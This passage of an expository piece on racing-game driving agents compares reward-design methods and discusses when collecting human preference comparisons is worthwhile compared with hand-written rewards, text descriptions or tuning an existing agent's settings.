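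| Multi-objective learning | Hand-written style rewards, then four weights | One policy for many settings | Yes | Speed, acceleration, jerk, route completion |
| Automated reward design | A sentence and some comments | Reward code, then a policy | No | Finishing place, contact time, time off the track |

These results help in deciding when preference comparisons are worth collecting, but they don't show which method is best, because no two of the studies used both the same task and the same test.

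If a style already has a good measurement, an engineer should use it. Saving fuel and driving fast need no human labels. The lap-time labels only set the weight on progress, which an engineer could have adjusted by hand. The case for learning even the aggressive reward from comparisons is less convincing than it first appears, because there were only two weights to adjust. An engineer would obviously have tried lowering the collision penalty and raising the overtaking weight first. The comparisons were more useful for choosing how much to change the weights, although they left much of that undecided.

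If people can describe the style, starting with text takes less human time than collecting comparisons. "Drive backwards" is clear without examples, but two people can accept "race hard but fairly" and picture different driving. Human comments in the automated system partly resolved that ambiguity. An engineer could try a few rounds of description first and collect comparisons only if viewers can still see that the resulting agents don't match the intended style.

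An existing agent with adjustable settings may already cover the style. If so, a few choices between its settings should be enough, with no need to learn a new reward. If none of the settings looks right to the people choosing, that is good evidence that a feature is missing.

Comparisons are most useful for a style that no existing setting produces and that people recognise easily but can't describe well enough for an engineer to program. Before paying for hundreds of labels, a team could ask several people to judge the same 30 pairs. If they mostly agree, they probably have the same style in mind. If they don't, training on a larger dataset would teach the car a compromise between several styles.

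Pressuring a rival without contact is a promising candidate for learning from preferences. Experienced racers would probably recognise it in a replay, but it doesn't show up in a collision count, and a penalty zone treats a threatening approach the same as two cars sharing a narrow corner. The learned reward would still need suitable inputs, such as how much room the agent leaves and whether the rival has to change line.
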